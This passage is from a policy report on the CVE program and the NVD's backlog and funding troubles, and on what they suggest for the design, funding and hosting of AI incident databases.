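CISA liked the idea of legal recognition but was wary of the details. At the Black Hat security conference in August, Cerkovnik said that a law could make the program less flexible if it "overdefine[d]" how to run it. She gave the example of a new pilot that lets selected AI companies assign CVE identifiers to vulnerabilities they find with their own models. The program might need AI experts in its leadership, she said, and strict rules about board seats could make it harder to add them. She did not say that this amendment would block the pilot, and the rotating seats for industry and researchers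 seem well suited to such experts.

By then the amendment had already failed without a vote by the full House, because the Rules Committee, which decides which amendments reach the floor, had not selected it. The security company runZero (2026) identifies it as Amendment 812 and dates the committee's decision on the bill to June 29.

The defense bill was still unfinished in the fall. On October 6, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) addressed lawmakers who were reconciling the House and Senate versions. In early November, industry groups were still lobbying to include an extension of a separate law on sharing information about cyber threats, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Negotiators could in principle add the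 CVE text too, but the best chance to include it had passed.

### CISA's September 2026 plan

In late September 2026, CISA published a framework for what it calls CVE's "Quality Era". It covers governance, participation, data infrastructure and the content of records. Possible measures include how quickly the program makes governance decisions, how reliably its systems run, what share of records meets quality criteria and how often records need correcting. Mascellino (2026) noted in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* that CISA set no targets or deadlines for these measures.

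Experts welcomed the aims but doubted that the plan would achieve much. In *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026), Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on software identifiers, said the plan ignored CVE's biggest problem, the large and growing share of new records without a machine-readable product identifier. This omission is serious because NIST's priority rule leaves more of the work of adding identifiers to whoever writes the CVE record. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck said that CISA could already measure many of the things it listed but doesn't publish the results. Publishing them would at least let outsiders see whether records improve.

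The experts O'Flaherty cites say the framework is mainly a response to the rising number of vulnerabilities. None of the measures Mascellino lists concerns funding. A year earlier, CISA was evaluating ways to diversify CVE's funding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program*. CISA has not announced another funder since.

CISA will also have to carry out the plan without Cerkovnik. *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October that she was leaving for a new job in November. CISA had already been through budget cuts, staff reductions and more than a year without a Senate-confirmed director.

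## Do these episodes show that AI incident databases should not depend on one government?

The two episodes show that relying on one government for money is risky, but not that more funders would keep an AI incident database working. CVE nearly lost its contract for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work. The NVD suffered mostly from a shortage of analysts and then from a surge of new records, and having several funders would not by itself fix either problem. The companies with the best information about AI incidents also have legal reasons to withhold it, a problem that matters much less for CVE.

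### Who makes the argument?

The argument for several funders or hosts begins with the growing use of AI incident records. A single publicly funded body that keeps those records can lose its funding or receive more reports than it can process, and either problem harms all of its users at once.

Cybersecurity writers have said much the same about CVE. FDD complained in July 2025 that the program had no guaranteed funding, statutory authority or formal governance structure. Writers on AI incidents don't seem to have taken this up. Even *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), an essay on why companies and governments share so little, mentions CVE only as an example of a system that governments know how to run. Applying the two episodes to AI is therefore an inference from software security that few people in the AI field have argued for or against.

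Several proposals from 2024 and early 2025 treat the NVD as a success. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a national AI incident hub at NIST in June 2024, four months after NIST had nearly stopped enriching records, and cited NIST's experience with the NVD as a qualification. That November, *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) called for one global AI vulnerability database that would work much like the NVD. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), a January memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), named the NVD among voluntary systems that had "achieved success". By then the NVD was a poor model for retaining analysts, although it had shown what a database can do with enough of them.

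An interruption would also do less harm for AI incidents, at least for now. If CVE stopped for a month, security teams would lose track of thousands of vulnerabilities that attackers could use, while a similar gap in the AIID would inconvenience researchers and regulators but put few people in immediate danger. The exception is a security flaw that affects many companies' models at once, where a delay could matter as much as it does for ordinary software.

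### Three bills in Congress

The link between the NVD's troubles and AI is most concrete in Congress, where three bills would have given NIST more work.

Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced the Secure AI Act in May 2024, when NIST was enriching almost no CVE records. The bill would have required NIST to create a public database of AI incidents and add AI vulnerabilities to the NVD. NIST would have had to decide whether each reported incident posed a serious enough risk to include.

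H.R. 9720, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024), asked NIST to add AI vulnerabilities to the NVD but only to study incident tracking. It made both tasks "subject to the availability of appropriations". The House Science Committee approved the bill on September 25, 2024, five days before NIST's own deadline for clearing the NVD backlog, which NIST missed.

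Deborah Ross, the bill's main sponsor, acknowledged "significant funding and scaling challenges that NIST has with the NVD" and said members were looking for ways to "get the money", according to CyberScoop's *House panel moves bill that adds AI systems to National Vulnerability Database* (2024). In *Congress Advances Bill to Add AI to National Vulnerability Database*, Lawinski (2024) warned that the bill would add to the workload of an already struggling team. Both were worried about how adding AI would affect the NVD, but neither concluded that AI records should have a different host.

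The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 9720, AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) estimated that NIST would need three employees and $3 million over five years. That averages $600,000 a year, about 8% of what the NVD cost in 2023. This funding might have covered writing definitions and holding meetings, but it would not have paid for many analysts to process AI records afterward.

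Rep. Deborah Ross tried again in June 2026 with H.R. 9333, which covers AI flaws in general. Her office again presented the NVD as the model, calling it "authoritative", two months after NIST had stopped trying to enrich every record.

| | What NIST would do | Money | Deadlines | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secure AI Act (2024) | Add AI vulnerabilities to the NVD; build a public AI incident database | None provided | 180 days to start on the NVD; one year for the database | Expired with that Congress in January 2025 |
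| H.R. 9720 (2024) | Add AI vulnerabilities to the NVD; study incident tracking | Subject to appropriations | Report to Congress within three years | Passed committee, then expired |
| H.R. 9333 (2026), as amended | Set up a national AI flaw database; study incident tracking | None provided | Report to Congress within three years | Passed committee 29–0 |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) would let NIST build a new database or adapt an existing one. NIST could also have universities or research institutions run it, which might keep AI flaws out of the NVD's queue. But the bill provides no source of money besides the government, and an outside operator can still lose government funding, as MITRE nearly did when its contract almost ran out.

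Without its own funding, the program would probably compete with the NVD for NIST's budget. According to the House Science Committee, members at the same session proposed and then withdrew amendments to another bill. The amendments would have raised the authorized funding for NIST's AI center to $100 million and let it hire enough technical experts.

### The case for a government database

In *Tracking AI Incidents and Vulnerabilities*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Castro argues that private databases have "neither the resources nor the stakeholder buy-in" to reach the scale that a government could. NIST could also get companies and researchers to agree on categories and on which events to report. Castro would still leave some records with other agencies. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, for example, would keep its own recall records and note when AI made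 a product unsafe, and NIST would combine the AI data from different agencies.

Croxton and colleagues, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, add that existing databases rely on news coverage, which probably captures a small fraction of incidents. A federal hub could accept confidential reports, protect technical details and follow up on credible threats. They choose NIST partly because it works closely with companies but doesn't regulate them. They estimate that the hub would cost $10–25 million a year, more than the whole NVD cost in 2023.

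Governments can also require companies to report incidents, which volunteer-run databases cannot do. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop, suggests a mandatory repository under federal oversight, so that reports would come first-hand and investigators could check them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the EU's existing deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which are two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for most others. California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

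This is a strong argument about getting information, but it doesn't show that a government database would last. Croxton and colleagues claim that it would, because a federal hub would be "statutorily guaranteed" while private databases depend on "their organizations' continued support". The AIID's appeal for money in January 2026 supports their point about private databases. But a law can create a program without funding it, and under their own proposal Congress would have to appropriate the funds. CVE, one of their models, nearly lost its contract ten months after the proposal.

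Having several government hosts doesn't solve this by itself. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026) that EU incident reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. California's law doesn't require public disclosure either. If one of these authorities stopped working, the others couldn't take over its records unless they already had copies.

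### Losing money and losing capacity

The NVD already had two funders, CISA and NIST, but both were US agencies that depended on Congress for funding. A second funder helps mainly if it can keep paying when the first can't.

A backup funder also has to be able to act in time. In April 2025 CISA apparently had the money for CVE but not the approval, so a funder with its own agreement with MITRE could have kept the program going. Extra money would have helped the NVD much less in February 2024, because its analysts' contract had lapsed. Akhoundali and colleagues blame the NVD's delays on both high volume and a lack of funding. That is fair for the period as a whole, but the two problems need different remedies. Money can pay for more analysts or better software, but only if someone plans for them before the backlog builds up.

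The AIID handles far fewer reports than the NVD. It has averaged roughly two a day, compared with nearly 350 new CVE records a day in August 2026. But AI incident reports could increase quickly. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) noted that incidents in the OECD's database rose almost 50% between April and October 2025.

Mengesha and colleagues warn that such counts mix up how much harm AI does per use, how much people use it, and how readily they report the harm. That is a good reason not to treat the 50% increase as a rise in danger. But the people who have to read the reports face the same work whatever caused the increase.

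H.R. 9333 could bring in far more reports, since it defines a flaw as anything that allows a violation of even an implicit policy, whether or not harm follows. If researchers use AI tools to find such flaws automatically, as they now do with software vulnerabilities, a national database could develop a backlog like the NVD's soon after opening. This is a guess, since nobody has measured how many reports the database would get, but CVE's doubling in 2026 makes it reasonable.

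### Are incidents harder to process than vulnerabilities?

AI incidents are usually harder to analyze than software vulnerabilities. An NVD analyst works from public material, and anyone with the software can often check the result. Someone processing an AI incident may first have to find out whether AI caused the harm. Turri lists several reasons why this is difficult: a failure may depend on where and how an organization used the system, a data update or retraining may have changed the system, and outsiders often can't work out the cause from its behavior.

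Classification takes judgment too. McGregor told the same NIST workshop that the AIID's 6,173 reports had meant "6,173 debates". Sidhu and colleagues found that the AIID hosts several classification schemes but has applied none of them to the whole database.

Even counting cases of harm is hard. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how many conversations with US users involved a chatbot encouraging self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failing to discourage them. They used a language model to search the AIID and found 12 matching incidents for 2025, with an estimated total of between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm. Six of the 12 were about individual people, but others summarized harm to many users. Giving each entry the same weight would hide nearly all of that difference in scale, and someone has to read the entries closely to find it.

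An AI incident database could therefore fall behind with far fewer reports than the NVD receives. Sidhu and colleagues warn that broader mandatory reporting may burden the authorities, particularly if staff have to review each report by hand. But not every report needs a full investigation at the start. Under the European Commission's draft forms, the initial report gives a likely cause and the final report gives the definitive one. A database that published initial reports promptly would at least stay usable while the investigations caught up, as CVE records remained available when the NVD stopped enriching them.

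### Why companies and governments don't share

McGregor meant the AIID to be part of a federated system in which companies and governments would collect and share incidents. Eight years later, McGregor writes that this system "has not materialized in the way we hoped". In the June essay, McGregor attributes this more to liability than to funding.

Companies know most about their own failures, but people who sue them can often obtain their incident reports, which are written records of harm. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. Many companies do collect complaints and bug reports, which contain some of the same information without describing it as harm. McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn what they learn into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability.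 That might make products safer, but it wouldn't add any incidents to a public database.

Others disagree about how serious the legal risk is. The Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national incident database, told Bloomberg Government that taking part would lower the risk because a company could show it had learned from incidents and acted reasonably. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, thought reporting could invite lawsuits, in which case the proposal would be unlikely to succeed. Both could be right, since records help a company that fixed the problem but hurt one that knew about it and did nothing. A company can't always tell in advance which position it will be in.

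Governments hesitate for a related reason. They have long shared security data, which most companies accept as useful, but collecting evidence that could make powerful companies liable is politically much harder. McGregor therefore recommends that governments start with AI security incidents, label them clearly as such and add other harms later. NIST currently plans a similar division. Its *AI Incident Management*, from the May workshop, describes one project on responding to attacks on AI systems and another on misuse and malfunctions, with particular attention to national security and public safety. Both projects would produce guidance rather than a database.

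Starting with security makes political sense, but governments would then begin with the kind of record that has already overwhelmed the NVD. This approach would also leave out cases like the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where there was no attacker and the government was responsible for the harm. A government may want to learn from its own failures, as McGregor points out, but it may also prefer not to publicize them. This is probably a better reason than either funding episode not to let one government control the main public record of AI incidents.

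### Would routing or an independent host help?

FLARE-AI, the reporting form that Longpre and colleagues built, lets people send a report to any of dozens of developers, government agencies and databases, and doesn't keep a central copy. A reporter fills in at least six fields and can add more, up to about 30. The system turns the answers into a machine-readable report and suggests recipients based on the AI model involved. The reporter can also download the report without sending it to anyone.

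If one recipient lost its funding, the others would still have the report. This protects only reports sent to several places, and people would still need a way to tell when entries in different databases described the same flaw. People would also still have to read the reports. FLARE-AI's better-organized information should save time on each one, but if reporting becomes easier, there will be more of them, and ten recipients may each review the same report, duplicating work as NIST and CISA did. Longpre and colleagues have tested prototypes with security researchers but have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases reporting or speeds up review.

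Having an independent third party collect reports could increase trust. Croxton and colleagues give the example of US aviation, where NASA runs a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration, so pilots don't have to report their mistakes directly to the regulator. A similar arrangement might persuade some AI companies and employees to report, especially with legal protection. But a third party can be independent of the regulator and still depend on government funding, as MITRE does in running CVE.

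Industry could fund incident databases instead of government. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a mandate to set up secure channels for sharing information about threats and dangerous capabilities. Such a channel could survive a cut in government spending, but it isn't a public record, and the forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

| | If a government stops paying | If reports exceed capacity |
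| --- | --- | --- |
| Second funder, same host | Helps, if it is independent and can pay quickly | Helps only if the money goes to staff or software in time |
| Routing to many recipients | Other recipients keep their copies | Saves some time per report but may increase the number |
| Independent third party | Helps only if it has other income | No direct help |
| Several hosts with shared data | Others can continue | Helps if they divide the work |

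Several hosts with shared data would offer the most protection, but McGregor has been unable to bring this about. R Street Institute's *Hidden Infrastructure* warns that unstable funding could split software security's common catalog. AI reporting is already split, so a similar breakup would do it little harm. But the existing databases can't back one another up until they exchange records.
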